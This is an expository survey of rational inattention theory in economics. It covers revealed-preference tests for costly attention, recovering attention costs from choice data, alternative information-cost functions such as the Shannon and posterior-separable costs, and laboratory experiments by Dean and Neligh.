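G(A₁, π₁) + … + G(A_J, π_J) ≥ G(A₁, π₂) + G(A₂, π₃) + … + G(A_J, π₁)

In a task with two equally likely states and the same reward for a right answer in either, choices fit costly attention only if accuracy does not fall when the reward rises.

Comparing menus two at a time is not always enough. Suppose three fair coins lie under three cups, and a person plays three rounds. Each round pays for correct guesses about two of the coins.

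| | Pays 4 for | Pays 6 for | The person looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | coin 1 | coin 2 | coin 1 |
| Round 2 | coin 2 | coin 3 | coin 2 |
| Round 3 | coin 3 | coin 1 | coin 3 |

The person always looks at the less valuable coin and guesses heads for the other, which earns an average of 7 per round. Looking at the more valuable coin would have earned an average of 8.

Any two of these rounds pass the test. If rounds 1 and 2 exchanged information structures, round 1 would earn 8, but in round 2 the person would know only coin 1, which doesn't matter there, and would earn 5. The total would fall from 14 to 13. But if the person checked the more valuable coin in all three rounds, the total would rise from 21 to 24. To explain the choices, coin 2 would have to take more effort to check than coin 1, coin 3 more than coin 2, and coin 1 more than coin 3, which is impossible.

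### Why hidden signals do not spoil the test

The analyst computes all this from revealed information structures, and the person may have known more than their choices show. The revealed structure replaces each true signal with the option the person chose after receiving it. This can merge signals or add noise, but it cannot add information about the state. The revealed structure is therefore the least informative of all the structures that could have produced the choices.

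The true and revealed structures are worth the same in the menu where the person used them, because they lead to the same choices. In any other menu, the true structure is worth at least as much as the revealed one, by Blackwell's theorem. So if exchanging the revealed structures between menus would raise the total payoff, exchanging the true ones would raise it by at least as much. A person who chooses optimally therefore won't appear to violate NIAC just because their choices don't reveal all their information.

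The same holds for NIAS. An option's expected payoff is linear in the posterior, so an option that is best after each of several signals is also best at the revealed posterior, which is an average of the posteriors after those signals.

### The representation theorem

Caplin and Dean proved that choices from finitely many menus are optimal under some attention cost if and only if they satisfy both NIAS and NIAC.

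Anyone who chooses optimally satisfies NIAS, for the reason just given. For NIAC, let π_j now be the structure the person truly used in menu A_j. Since they preferred it to the structure they used in the next menu of the sequence,

G(A_j, π_j) − K(π_j) ≥ G(A_j, π_{j+1}) − K(π_{j+1})

When we add up these inequalities, with the last menu followed by the first, every cost appears once on each side and cancels. This leaves the NIAC inequality for the true structures. Replacing the true structures with the revealed ones doesn't change the left side and can only lower the right, so the revealed structures satisfy NIAC too.

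The other half of the proof must construct an attention cost from the data. Caplin and Dean treat this as an assignment problem in which J information structures are matched to J menus, and matching π_l to A_j has value G(A_j, π_l). Any rearrangement of the observed matches breaks down into separate cycles. Under NIAC, no cycle raises the total value, so the observed matching is optimal.

Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann had studied such problems in 1957, in work on where to locate economic activities. If plants are matched to sites in the way that maximises total profit, there are rents at which every plant prefers its own site. By the same result, there are prices K_j at which every menu does best with its own information structure:

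G(A_j, π_j) − K_j ≥ G(A_j, π_l) − K_l

Caplin and Dean use these prices as the attention cost and assign an infinite cost to every structure not in the data. The person's attention is then optimal in every menu, and NIAS ensures that their choices of options are optimal too.

If the person in the two-menu example had been more accurate in menu A and less accurate in menu B, some attention costs would fit the choices. The more accurate structure would have to cost between 0.83 and 1.25 more than the other. The same kind of reasoning bounds attention costs in any data that pass the test.

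Dean describes a second proof, based on the design of taxes. A government that wants people in different circumstances to take different actions must tax each action so that each person finds the intended one worthwhile. Finding an attention cost is the same problem, with menus as the circumstances and information structures as the actions.

### Differences the test cannot detect

Infinite costs for everything unobserved look artificial. Caplin and Dean show, however, that any data passing the test also fit an attention cost with three more plausible properties:

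- More informative structures never cost less.
- A person can choose between two structures at random, at no more than their average cost.
- Paying no attention is free.

A real person could violate any of these assumptions and still pass the test. For example, someone who works beside a loud radio would have to make an effort *not* to hear the weather forecast, so knowing less costs them more. But if their choices pass the test, a cost that never falls as information increases will explain them equally well.

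Suppose the data include two structures, and the person used the less informative one in some menu. The more informative one would have been worth at least as much in that menu, so any cost function that fits the data must assign it at least as high a cost. The data don't directly constrain the costs of structures the person never used, so the analyst is free to fill them in. Caplin and Dean start by giving each garbling of an observed structure the lowest cost among the observed structures that are more informative than it.

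The assumption that more information always costs strictly more is stronger, and some data that pass the test contradict it. Menu A from the example, taken alone, is one such case. The person averages 10 by being right two times in three, but would also average 10 by always taking the option that pays 20 in state 2. The choices satisfy NIAC because there is no second menu to compare, and they satisfy NIAS because the person is indifferent whenever they take the other option. But the person gains nothing from attention, so if it had cost them anything, they would have done better not to look.

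The test also cannot distinguish a person who plans all their learning in advance from one who learns in stages and decides after each stage whether to continue. Caplin and Dean prove that NIAS and NIAC characterise the choices of both, provided that the total attention cost is the sum of the costs of the stages.

Even a person with a fixed capacity, as in Sims's original model, passes the test for costly attention, because their attention cost is zero for every information structure within the capacity and infinite beyond it. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter test for such people, called No Improving Switches (NIS). If the same information structures are always available at no cost, then no structure the person used in one menu should have earned them more in another menu than the structure they used there.

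They apply it to a ball-counting experiment in which subjects were right 67% of the time when a right answer earned 5 points and 71% when it earned 40. NIAC allows accuracy to rise with the reward, but NIS does not, because subjects could have averaged 3.55 points instead of 3.34 in the 5-point task by attending as closely as they did in the 40-point one.

### Unknown payoffs and priors

An analyst who does not know the utility function or the prior can test whether any utility and prior would satisfy both conditions. In Caplin and Dean's version of this test, the analyst again has to exclude indifference. If the prior is known, the conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown utilities, which a computer can easily check. If the prior is also unknown, the inequalities contain products of unknowns and are harder to solve. Some data still fail for every utility and prior. One case is the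 earlier example of a person who identifies the state to get their preferred prize when there are three options, but not when there are only two.

Data that pass can also narrow down the utilities. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Revealed Bayesian Learning*, give an example with a good, a middle and a bad prize. The utility of the good prize is set to 1 and that of the bad one to 0, and the middle prize has unknown utility m. Two states are equally likely. A person can bet on either state, winning the good prize if right and the bad one if wrong, or take the middle prize for sure. With only the two bets on offer, they bet correctly 80% of the time in each state. With all three options, they choose as follows.

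| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Bet on state 2 | 10% | 40% |
| Middle prize | 40% | 60% |

When the person takes the middle prize, a bet on state 2 would have won 60% of the time, so m is at least 0.6. When they bet on state 2, they win 80% of the time, so m is at most 0.8. NIAC requires only that m be at least 0.6, so it doesn't narrow this range.

Stronger assumptions about attention narrow the range of m. If the person has a fixed capacity, m must be at least 0.7. If their information is the same in both menus, m must be exactly 0.8, because the choices then make sense only if, at one of their posteriors, the person is indifferent between betting on state 2 and taking the middle prize. An analyst who wrongly assumed fixed information would report a precise utility that the data do not support.

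### When costs do not simply subtract

The costs cancelled in the proof because the model subtracts them from the payoff at the same rate in every menu. This rules out ordinary cases such as when learning takes time and people discount delayed rewards. The cost of attention then grows with the payoffs, because people lose more by waiting for a large reward than for a small one.

*Costly information acquisition* (Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck, 2020) provides tests for costs that multiply the payoff or combine with it in a more general way, including an unknown delay. *Subjective Waiting Costs* (Higashi, Hyogo and Takeoka, 2018) also studies costs that multiply the payoff, but uses people's preferences over menus instead of their choices in each state.

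A dislike of waiting could explain the two-menu violation. Suppose that 2/3 accuracy is immediate, but reaching 3/4 accuracy takes time and the delay shrinks every payoff by a ninth. Higher accuracy is then worth 11.25 × 8/9 = 10 in menu A and 7.5 × 8/9 ≈ 6.67 in menu B. In both menus this equals the value of lower accuracy, so both of the person's choices are optimal, even though NIAC rejects the data.

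Costly attention cannot explain the three-coin data, however payoff and attention combine, as long as a higher payoff is better. In round 1, the person could have earned 8 by looking at coin 2, but in round 2 they earned only 7 by doing so. So they must have been better off in round 1 than in round 2. By the same argument, they were better off in round 2 than in round 3, and in round 3 than in round 1, which is impossible.

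### The link to consumer theory

Such loops are familiar from the theory of consumer choice. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, economists call the first basket "revealed preferred" to the second. Purchases satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, if no chain of these comparisons ends with a basket the shopper bought when the first basket in the chain was strictly cheaper. By a theorem going back to Sydney Afriat in 1967, purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with consumption explains them.

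Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention*, show that NIAC is a special case of GARP. They replace baskets of goods with information structures, and use Blackwell's ranking in place of having more of every good. The analyst knows the payoffs and looks for an attention cost, whereas in the classical problem the analyst knows the budgets and looks for a utility function.

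Afriat's inequalities contain a separate multiplier for each decision, and NIAC is what remains when all the multipliers are equal. If they can differ, the condition becomes

w_j G(A_j, π_j) − K_j ≥ w_j G(A_j, π_l) − K_l

where w_j is a positive weight on payoffs in menu j. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy call the resulting test the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Rational Inattention. It lets the trade-off between payoff and attention vary from menu to menu. They apply it to YouTube, where the viewers of different categories of video may have different attention spans.

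The two-menu data also pass this test if payoffs have at least 1.5 times as much weight in menu B as in menu A. The extra accuracy can then cost enough to deter the person in menu A but not in menu B. The three-coin data fail with any weights, because looking at the more valuable coin would have raised the payoff in every round.

This flexibility makes the results harder to use, because an analyst who allows a different weight in every menu can no longer compare the cost of attention with the payoffs on a single scale. The additive model is more restrictive, but if the data pass its test, the analyst can learn more about the size of the costs.

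### Finite samples

The theorem applies to exact choice probabilities, but an experimenter has only estimates. Suppose a subject's true accuracy rises from 70% to 75% when the reward goes up, and the experimenter observes 50 choices at each reward. In about a quarter of such experiments, the subject will by chance be less accurate at the higher reward. An analyst who treated the estimates as exact would therefore reject the theory for many people who satisfy it.

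Caplin and Dean therefore count a violation against a subject only if it is statistically significant. But this test can miss a real violation when the sample is small. If the estimates are noisy, finding no significant violation is weak evidence that the subject's choices fit costly attention.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence when the test is easier to pass. If a subject's accuracy had no relation to the reward, it would still rise from a low reward to a high one half the time. With four rewards, only one ordering in 24 has accuracy rising at every step. Caplin and Dean address this by simulating subjects who choose at random and comparing them with the real ones.

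They compare violations by size, measured as the payoff a subject loses by not exchanging information structures in the best way. In the two-menu example, this loss is 0.42 out of a possible 17.92, or about 2%. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy adapt several other measures from consumer theory, including one based on the smallest change that would make the data pass.

In their work on NIS, Caplin and colleagues distinguish the size of a violation from its statistical significance, because a large sample can make a trivial violation significant, while a serious violation can go undetected in a small sample. This distinction is especially important for NIS, which requires accuracy to be identical at all rewards in a symmetric task. Estimates from a finite sample will almost never be identical, even if a person's accuracy never changes.

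Pooling many subjects reduces sampling error but can hide violations. If every subject satisfies NIAS and NIAC with the same payoffs and prior, their pooled choices do too, because pooling only discards information about who made each choice. But suppose one subject's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% as the reward rises, while another's rises from 60% to 80%. Their average accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, so the pooled data pass even though no attention cost explains the first subject's choices.

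## Recovering the attention cost when payoffs are known

If a person's choices satisfy NIAS and NIAC, at least one attention cost explains them, and usually many do. An analyst who knows the payoffs can rule out some of these costs by asking what the person would have gained from attending more or less closely.

Suppose two states are equally likely. A person names the right one 60% of the time when a right answer earns 10, and 80% of the time when it earns 20. At the lower reward, 80% accuracy would have earned 2 more on average. The person chose not to improve, so the extra attention costs at least 2. At the higher reward, the same improvement was worth 4 and the person made it, so the extra attention costs at most 4.

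### Bounds from a few menus

Caplin and Dean apply this reasoning to any two menus. Let a person use information structure π_A in menu A and π_B in menu B, and let G again be the expected payoff before attention costs. Then

K(π_B) − K(π_A) ≥ G(A, π_B) − G(A, π_A)

and

K(π_B) − K(π_A) ≤ G(B, π_B) − G(B, π_A)

The first inequality holds because the person preferred π_A in menu A, and the second because they preferred π_B in menu B.

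A third menu can narrow the range. If the person is right 70% of the time at a reward of 15, going from 60% to 70% costs between 1 and 1.5, and going from 70% to 80% costs between 1.5 and 2. Going from 60% to 80% therefore costs between 2.5 and 3.5. Caplin and Dean take the tightest bounds over all such chains of menus. If a person switches structures between two menus with almost identical payoffs, those two menus alone determine the difference in cost between the structures almost exactly.

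These are all differences in cost. Spending an extra 3 units of effort on every task, however little the person learns, would not change their choices. To recover levels, the analyst has to assume that paying no attention has zero cost. At the lower reward, the person earned 6 and would have earned 5 by guessing, so 60% accuracy costs at most 1. Combined with the differences above, this means that 80% accuracy costs between 2 and 5. Choice data cannot refute the assumption, because any data that pass the test are consistent with some cost function in which paying no attention has zero cost.

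The data also give a lower bound, but only a lower bound, on the attention cost of structures the person never used. For example, one such structure always identifies state 1 but identifies state 2 only a quarter of the time. Blackwell's ranking does not order it relative to the structure the person chose at a reward of 10, which is right 60% of the time in both states. But at that reward the unused structure would have earned 6.25 before attention costs, compared with 6 for the chosen one, so it must cost at least 0.25 more.

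### Reward as price, accuracy as output

With enough reward levels, the bounds converge to a single number. *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018) shows how to compute it by treating the person as a competitive firm, with accuracy as the output and the reward as its price. Such a firm produces until its marginal cost equals the price, so its supply curve gives its marginal cost at each level of output, and adding these up gives the total cost.

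Let p(r) be the person's accuracy at reward r, and c(p) the lowest attention cost at which they can reach accuracy p. The person maximises r·p − c(p), so when the cost curve is smooth, its slope at the chosen accuracy equals r. Adding up the slopes gives

c(p(r)) = r·p(r) − ∫₀ʳ p(t) dt

The first term is the person's average payoff. The integral is what remains of it after subtracting the attention cost, and it corresponds to the firm's producer surplus.

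The Shannon cost provides a check. With two equally likely states, it implies the logistic curve p(t) = exp(t/λ)/(1 + exp(t/λ)). The integral is then λ log(1 + exp(r/λ)) − λ log 2. Since log p = r/λ − log(1 + exp(r/λ)) and log(1 − p) = −log(1 + exp(r/λ)), the formula becomes

c(p) = λ[log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

This is λ times the reduction in entropy from the prior to the posterior, which is the Shannon cost. With λ = 5 and a reward of 10, the person earns 8.8 on average and the integral is 7.2, so the cost is 1.6, as before.

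The whole curve matters because people who are equally accurate at one reward can have very different attention costs. The three people below each choose correctly 88% of the time when the reward is 10.

| Accuracy at lower rewards | Attention cost at reward 10 | Payoff after attention |
|---|---|---|
| Already 88% at any reward | 0 | 8.8 |
| Rises along the logistic curve | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Stays at 50% until the reward reaches 10 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

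An employer who looked only at error rates at the current wage would consider them identical. The last person gains no more from the task than they would by guessing.

The method also works for tasks other than guessing. For any menu, the analyst multiplies all payoffs by a factor t and records the expected payoff from the person's choices, valued at the original payoffs. This expected payoff replaces accuracy in the formula. Caplin and colleagues suggest scaling payoffs with lotteries, so that the choice counts with probability t and otherwise the person receives a prize worth zero. An employer does much the same thing by checking a random share of a worker's output and paying for correct work only when it is checked.

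Real data cover only a few rewards. Suppose someone with a Shannon cost and λ = 5 is right 73%, 88% and 98% of the time at rewards of 5, 10 and 20. From these choices alone, and assuming inattention is free, an analyst can infer only that the cost of 98% accuracy is between 1.8 and 4.7. The true cost is 3.0. Observing every whole-number reward from 1 to 20 would narrow the range to a width of about 0.5. The analyst could instead assume a formula for the cost and fit it to the few points available, which gives a precise answer that depends on the formula.

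The method assumes that the attention cost does not depend on the payoffs, just as a factory's technology does not depend on the price of what it makes. If high stakes make people anxious and so less able to concentrate, the recovered cost will be wrong. The method does allow the cost to depend on how the options are presented, and an analyst can recover a separate cost curve for each presentation. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* similarly estimates the unit cost of information from choice data and lets it vary with observed conditions.

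The formula assigns a cost of zero to any accuracy the person reaches without a reward. Someone who is right 60% of the time without a reward may be looking out of habit or may enjoy the task, and the formula treats both cases the same. The method also cannot detect a stretch of the cost curve that bulges upwards. As the reward rises, a person facing such a curve jumps from the accuracy at one end of the bulge to the accuracy at the other, so the recovered curve joins the two ends with a straight line.

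The recovered curve also applies only to one menu and its scaled versions. It shows the lowest attention cost of reaching each expected payoff from those menus, which may involve telling only a few states apart. It doesn't show the attention cost of learning distinctions that don't affect those payoffs.

### What people will pay for a menu

An analyst can recover the cost of every information structure from a different kind of data, the sure payoff that a person considers exactly as good as each menu of options. In *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs*, de Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017) consider a person who chooses a menu today and can learn about the state tomorrow, before picking an option from it. The more attention a menu requires, the less it is worth to someone who finds attention costly.

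Menus with a single option require no learning, so they reveal utility and the prior. Choices among lotteries with known odds give the utility of each prize. If a bet that yields 10 units of utility in state 1 and nothing in state 2 is worth 7 units to the person, they assign state 1 a probability of 70%. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the payoffs or the prior in advance.

Larger menus reveal the attention cost. Write V(F) for the value the person places on menu F. They could always plan to use information structure π, so V(F) is at least G(F, π) − K(π), which means that K(π) is at least G(F, π) − V(F). Every menu gives a lower bound of this kind. de Oliveira and colleagues prove that the highest of these bounds is the cost itself:

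K(π) = sup_F [G(F, π) − V(F)]

For example, take the structure that is right 88% of the time in both states, and a person with a Shannon cost and λ = 5. Each menu below pays a reward for naming the right state.

| Reward | Expected payoff with 88% accuracy | Value of the menu | Lower bound on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 17.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 |

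The bound is highest at a reward of 10, where it equals the true cost of 1.6 because the person would choose 88% accuracy. At the other rewards, the person prefers a different accuracy, so the menu is worth more than it would be at 88% accuracy, and the bound is below the true cost.

This cost is unique only among convex costs that are zero for learning nothing and never fall as information improves, because other costs can differ without affecting behaviour. For example, nobody uses an information structure that costs more than a more informative one, so raising its cost further changes nothing. Caplin and Dean's choice data also fit costs with these properties, but whether such data can be used to identify a single cost function was an open question when de Oliveira and colleagues wrote.

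This method works without records of choices in each state, but it relies on people to predict their own attention. Someone who underestimates how tedious it is to compare insurance plans will pay too much for the chance to choose from a long list of them, and the analyst's estimate of the attention cost will be too low.

Preferences over menus can also show whether people adjust their attention at all. Suppose one menu pays 10 for correctly naming how a first coin landed, and another pays 10 for doing the same with a second coin. With λ = 5, each menu is worth 7.2. If a random draw decides which menu counts, but only after the person has finished learning, each coin matters only half the time. The person then studies both less closely, and the draw between menus is worth 6.2. They would pay up to about 1 to have the draw before they start learning. A person whose information never changes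 would pay nothing, because they would learn the same things either way.

de Oliveira and Mensch add two conditions on preferences over menus that hold exactly when the attention cost is posterior-separable and reasonably smooth. The function of the posterior behind the cost is then also unique, once utility is fixed and the function is normalised to be zero at the prior and never negative.

One condition, Ignorance Equivalence, requires that for every menu there is a single option that is as good as the whole menu and adds no value when included in it. In the guessing task with a reward of 10 and λ = 5, a sure payoff of 7.2 is such an option. A person whose attention cost is the square of mutual information violates the condition. Suppose their best plan for a menu earns G and costs K, and a sure payoff of G − K is added to the menu. They can now randomly follow the old plan half the time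 and take the sure payoff otherwise. This halves the mutual information and cuts the cost to a quarter, so they are K/4 better off.

The other condition, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, requires that if two menus are each worth no more than the options they share, combining them adds no value. A cost with a kink can violate this condition, as in an example adapted from de Oliveira and Mensch. Two states are equally likely, and a posterior that gives state 1 probability p contributes 16(|p − ½| + (p − ½)²) to the cost. A safe option pays nothing, and a bet on either state pays 19 if right and loses 21 if wrong.

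Learning the state for certain costs 12. With only one bet available, the person would win 19 half the time, an average of 9.5, so learning the state is not worthwhile, and neither is learning less. With both bets, they win 19 every time and keep 7 after the cost of learning. The bets are valuable only together because the kink makes even a little learning costly, and the second bet gives the person another use for what they learn.

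### Testing for posterior separability

Few analysts will ever observe preferences over all menus. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, gives a test that uses state-dependent choice data instead. Write γ_s for the posterior after signal s and P(s) for the probability of that signal. A posterior-separable cost has the form

K(π) = Σ_s P(s) ψ(γ_s)

where ψ is convex and equals zero at the prior. Each posterior adds its own amount to the total, whatever other posteriors the person might have reached. So if we take the posteriors a person used in several menus and redistribute them among those menus, the total attention cost stays the same, provided that the posteriors in each menu still average to the prior. No such exchange should raise the total payoff. NIAC considers exchanges of whole information structures only, so it is easier to pass.

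Suppose two states are equally likely. Menu A has a safe option that pays nothing and a bet on each state. Each bet pays 30 if right and loses 70 if wrong. Menu B has the safe option and a bet on state 1 with stakes a fifth smaller, so it pays 24 if right and loses 56 if wrong. Offered menu A, a person bets on state 2 one time in five and is right in 90% of those cases, but never bets on state 1. Offered menu B, they bet on state 1 one time in five and are right in 90% of those cases.

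The person averages 4 from menu A and 3.2 from menu B, for a total of 7.2. Exchanging the two structures would earn 4 from A and nothing from B, so the data satisfy NIAC. But if menu A had both of the posteriors that led to bets, and menu B had only weak evidence that never justifies a bet, menu A alone would earn 8. This is more than 7.2, so no posterior-separable cost can explain these choices. A cost that rises steeply as people tire could explain them, because catching both kinds of opportunity would then take more than twice the effort of catching one.

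Denti also shows how to estimate the cost without choosing a formula for it, and proposes a more general class for situations where posterior separability is implausible. *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* (Mensch and Malik, 2023) instead strengthens posterior separability. In its class, the cost depends only on the chooser's expected value of some quantity after learning. One example is a cost proportional to the expected fall in variance.

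### Choosing a formula

Most applied work assumes a formula with a few parameters. The Shannon cost has only one:

K(π) = λ[H(μ) − Σ_s P(s) H(γ_s)]

where H is entropy and μ is the prior. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, identify two patterns of behaviour that together single it out among posterior-separable costs.

The first pattern is called Locally Invariant Posteriors. If a person's prior changes but is still a weighted average of the posteriors they used before, they keep the same posteriors but reach them with different frequencies. This explains why the revealed posteriors in the guessing task stayed at 88% when the prior moved from 50% to 70%. No weighted average of those posteriors equals 90%, so at that prior the person stops looking.

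This pattern characterises *uniformly* posterior-separable costs, which use the same convex function at every prior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a 2022 textbook, notes that if a cost is posterior-separable but not uniformly so, acquiring two signals in sequence may cost more in one order than in the other.

The other pattern is Only Payoffs Matter. If each option pays the same in one state as in another, the person treats the two states alike, however different they look. A 2019 version of the same paper relies on a closely related condition, Invariance under Compression, under which merging or splitting such states never changes choices. Among uniformly posterior-separable costs, only the Shannon cost satisfies this condition. Suppose a screen shows between 1 and 100 red balls, every number is equally likely, and a person earns 10 for saying correctly whether there are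 more than 50. With λ = 5, the Shannon cost implies 88% accuracy whether there are 51 red balls or 100.

Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, propose a cost that allows for such differences. The analyst groups similar states into neighbourhoods, which can overlap, and each neighbourhood N_i has its own unit cost c_i. In a simple version,

ψ(γ) = Σ_i c_i Σ_{ω∈N_i} γ(ω) log[γ(ω)/γ(N_i)]

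where γ(N_i) is the total probability of the neighbourhood, and the attention cost is the expected value of ψ at the posterior minus its value at the prior. With a single neighbourhood that contains every state, this is the Shannon cost.

For example, suppose four equally likely states lie in a row and each adjacent pair forms a neighbourhood. A person earns 10 for saying correctly whether the state is in the lower or upper half. If the unit costs are equal and set so that average accuracy is 88%, the person is right 81% of the time in the two middle states and 95% of the time in the outer ones. Under the Shannon cost, accuracy would be 88% in all four. An experiment with only two states could not distinguish the neighbourhood-based cost from the Shannon cost, because both states would be in the same neighbourhood.

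Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz's log-likelihood-ratio cost can also make similar states harder to tell apart. Lipnowski and Ravid state it in terms of posteriors, but it is easier to interpret in terms of signals:

K(π) = Σ_{ω,ω′} θ(ω, ω′) Σ_s π(s|ω) log[π(s|ω)/π(s|ω′)]

The inner sum measures how strongly the signals distinguish state ω from state ω′, and the analyst can choose a larger coefficient θ(ω, ω′) for pairs that are hard to tell apart. Unlike the Shannon cost, this cost doesn't depend on the prior. With λ = 5, the Shannon cost of signals that are right 88% of the time in both states is 1.6 when the states are equally likely, but only 0.6 when one state has a prior probability of 90%. That drop seems hard to justify if the signals come from a laboratory test with a fixed price.

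The two costs also rise by different amounts when a test is repeated. A second independent reading from the same test doubles the log-likelihood-ratio cost, just as a second respondent doubles the bill of a pollster who pays each the same fee. The second reading raises the Shannon cost by only about 50%, to 2.4, because it often repeats what the first showed.

An analyst can tell several of these costs apart by varying the reward and the prior. The first three rows of the next table have two equally likely states, and each cost is set so that a reward of 10 produces 88% accuracy. The quadratic cost is proportional to the expected squared distance between posterior and prior.

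| | Shannon | Quadratic | Log-likelihood-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reward 5 | 73% | 69% | 77% |
| Accuracy at reward 10 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Accuracy at reward 20 | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Revealed posterior for the likelier state when its prior is 70% (reward 10) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Revealed posterior for the other state | 88% | 88% | 84% |

Accuracy responds least to the reward under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which assigns an infinite cost to certainty. In the last two rows, the change in the prior shifts the posteriors under this cost but not under the Shannon and quadratic costs, because those two are uniformly posterior-separable.

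People in perceptual experiments often respond less to rewards than the Shannon cost predicts. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition*, propose a family of costs that lets the analyst choose how strongly accuracy responds. Their general formula is

K(π) = min_α Σ_s α(s) f(π(s|ω₁)/α(s), …, π(s|ω_n)/α(s))

where f is a convex function that is zero when all its arguments equal one. The distribution α is the single set of signal probabilities that best approximates those in all the states, and information costs more the further the states depart from it. The family includes every posterior-separable cost.

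When f is a prior-weighted sum of separate terms, one for each state, its curvature controls how accuracy rises with the reward. Except for the Shannon cost, these separable costs are not posterior-separable, so an analyst who assumes posterior separability could not recover them from the data. Bloedel and colleagues also offer a posterior-separable cost for states that fall into natural groups. The person first learns which group contains the state, then learns about the states within that group. The resulting choices resemble the nested logit, a standard model in which some options are closer substitutes than others.

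## What laboratory experiments have found

Different attention costs imply different responses to a larger reward, a new prior or a finer distinction, and an experimenter can vary all of these. Dean and Neligh (2023) varied them in the laboratory for *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. Their subjects adjusted their attention to incentives, as the theory requires, but the Shannon cost described their choices badly. An earlier version, Dean and Neligh (2018), describes four of the experiments in detail. The subjects were students at New York University and Columbia.

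### Fixing the prior and the payoffs

In the standard task, subjects see 100 red and blue balls on a screen. Dean's *Rational Inattention in Economic Choice* reports that when subjects have to tell 49 red balls from 51, they are right about 70% of the time. They could be right every time by counting every ball, but very few do. Rushing gains them nothing, because everyone has to stay until the last person finishes.

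Before the screen appears, experimenters fix the prior by telling subjects how likely each number of red balls is. They rearrange the balls between screens so that nobody can learn to recognise a pattern. Telling subjects the prior works only if they take it in, and Dean and Neligh concede that some may not have noticed when it changed.

Researchers must take more care to ensure that they know people's utilities. In experiments where the size of the reward matters, a right answer earns probability points, each of which adds one percentage point to the chance of winning a prize. Caplin and colleagues set the utility of the prize at 100 and of no prize at 0, so p points have a utility of exactly p if people maximise expected utility. When an experiment has only two outcomes, such as $10 or nothing, cash works just as well because researchers can set the utilities of those outcomes at 100 and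 0.

The assumption fails for people who overweight small chances, because they value 5 points more than an eighth as much as 40 points. The utility scale also depends on the prize, so an attention cost measured in chances of winning $40 can't be compared with one measured in chances of winning $10 unless the analyst knows how much more the larger prize is worth to the participant.

The stakes are also smaller than they look, because Dean and Neligh paid for only one question, drawn at random from the whole session. In an experiment with 200 questions and a $40 prize, a right answer worth 95 points adds 19 cents to a subject's expected earnings, and one worth 5 points adds 1 cent.

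### Adding an option

The first of the four experiments tested whether people adjust their attention at all. In a random utility model, adding an option to a menu can never make people choose an existing option more often. The same is true of signal detection theory, a model from psychology in which people receive a signal of fixed quality and then choose as well as they can. A rationally inattentive person can break this rule, because a new option may give them a reason to look more closely. Matějka and McKay had described such a case, and Dean and Neligh recreated it in the lab.

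Two states were equally likely. Option a paid 50 points for certain, and option b paid slightly less in state 1 and slightly more in state 2, for example 40 and 55. With those payoffs, knowing the state was worth only 2.5 points on average. The experimenters then added option c, which paid 100 points in state 1 and nothing in state 2, raising the value of knowing the state to 27.5 points. A subject who now studied the screen would find half the time that the state was 2, where b was the best option.

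Twenty-eight subjects faced each menu 75 times. In state 2, they chose b 28% of the time when c was unavailable and 56% of the time when it was available. In state 1, where b is a mistake, the increase from 5% to 7% was not significant. The share choosing b in state 2 rose under all four pairs of payoffs that Dean and Neligh tried, but with only seven subjects per pair, the smallest increase could easily be due to chance. Tested individually, 39% of subjects violated the rule significantly. No theory with fixed information can explain these violations, whatever tastes it allows.

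### Raising the reward

In the second experiment, 52 subjects judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, which were equally likely. They answered 50 questions at each of four rewards for a right answer. The accuracy figures below come from the published choice frequencies, which Caplin and colleagues reprint. The third column gives the λ that would produce each accuracy under the Shannon cost. The last column gives the accuracy the Shannon cost predicts at each reward if λ is set to match the choices at 40 points.

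| Reward in points | Accuracy | Implied λ | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 | 53% |
| 40 | 71% | 45 | 71% |
| 70 | 72% | 74 | 83% |
| 95 | 75% | 86 | 89% |

Pooled across subjects, the choices satisfy NIAS, since people named each state more often when it was true. They also satisfy NIAC, since accuracy never fell as the reward rose. Dean and Neligh also tested each subject separately and found no significant violation of either condition for 81%. Another 17% violated only NIAC and 2% only NIAS. Subjects were more accurate in whichever block of questions they saw first, and excluding that block raises the share with no violation to 88%.

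Accuracy rose with reward far too slowly to fit the Shannon cost. Its one free parameter, λ, would have to be twelve times as large at the highest reward as at the lowest. Overweighting of small chances cannot plausibly explain the gap, because with λ at 86, a reward of 5 points would have to be valued like 61 to produce 67% accuracy.

Pooling data from people with different attention costs could account for this. For example, one person might have a Shannon cost with λ = 1 and another a Shannon cost with λ = 1,000. The first is almost always right and the second does barely better than guessing, so their average accuracy is 75% at a reward of 5 and 76% at a reward of 95. Fitting one λ to the average at each reward would give about 5 at the low reward and 82 at the high one, although both people fit the Shannon cost perfectly.

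Evidence against the Shannon cost therefore has to come from data on individual subjects. Dean and Neligh used each subject's accuracy at one reward to predict their accuracy at a higher one, which gave 221 comparisons. Accuracy improved significantly less than the Shannon cost implies in 66 comparisons and significantly more in 8. Twenty-one subjects departed significantly from the prediction only by improving too little, 4 only by improving too much, and 21 showed no significant departure. Some screens may be harder than others, which would make one person's accuracy rise less with the reward, as pooling subjects does, but Dean and Neligh expect difficulty to vary little because each screen has 100 randomly placed balls.

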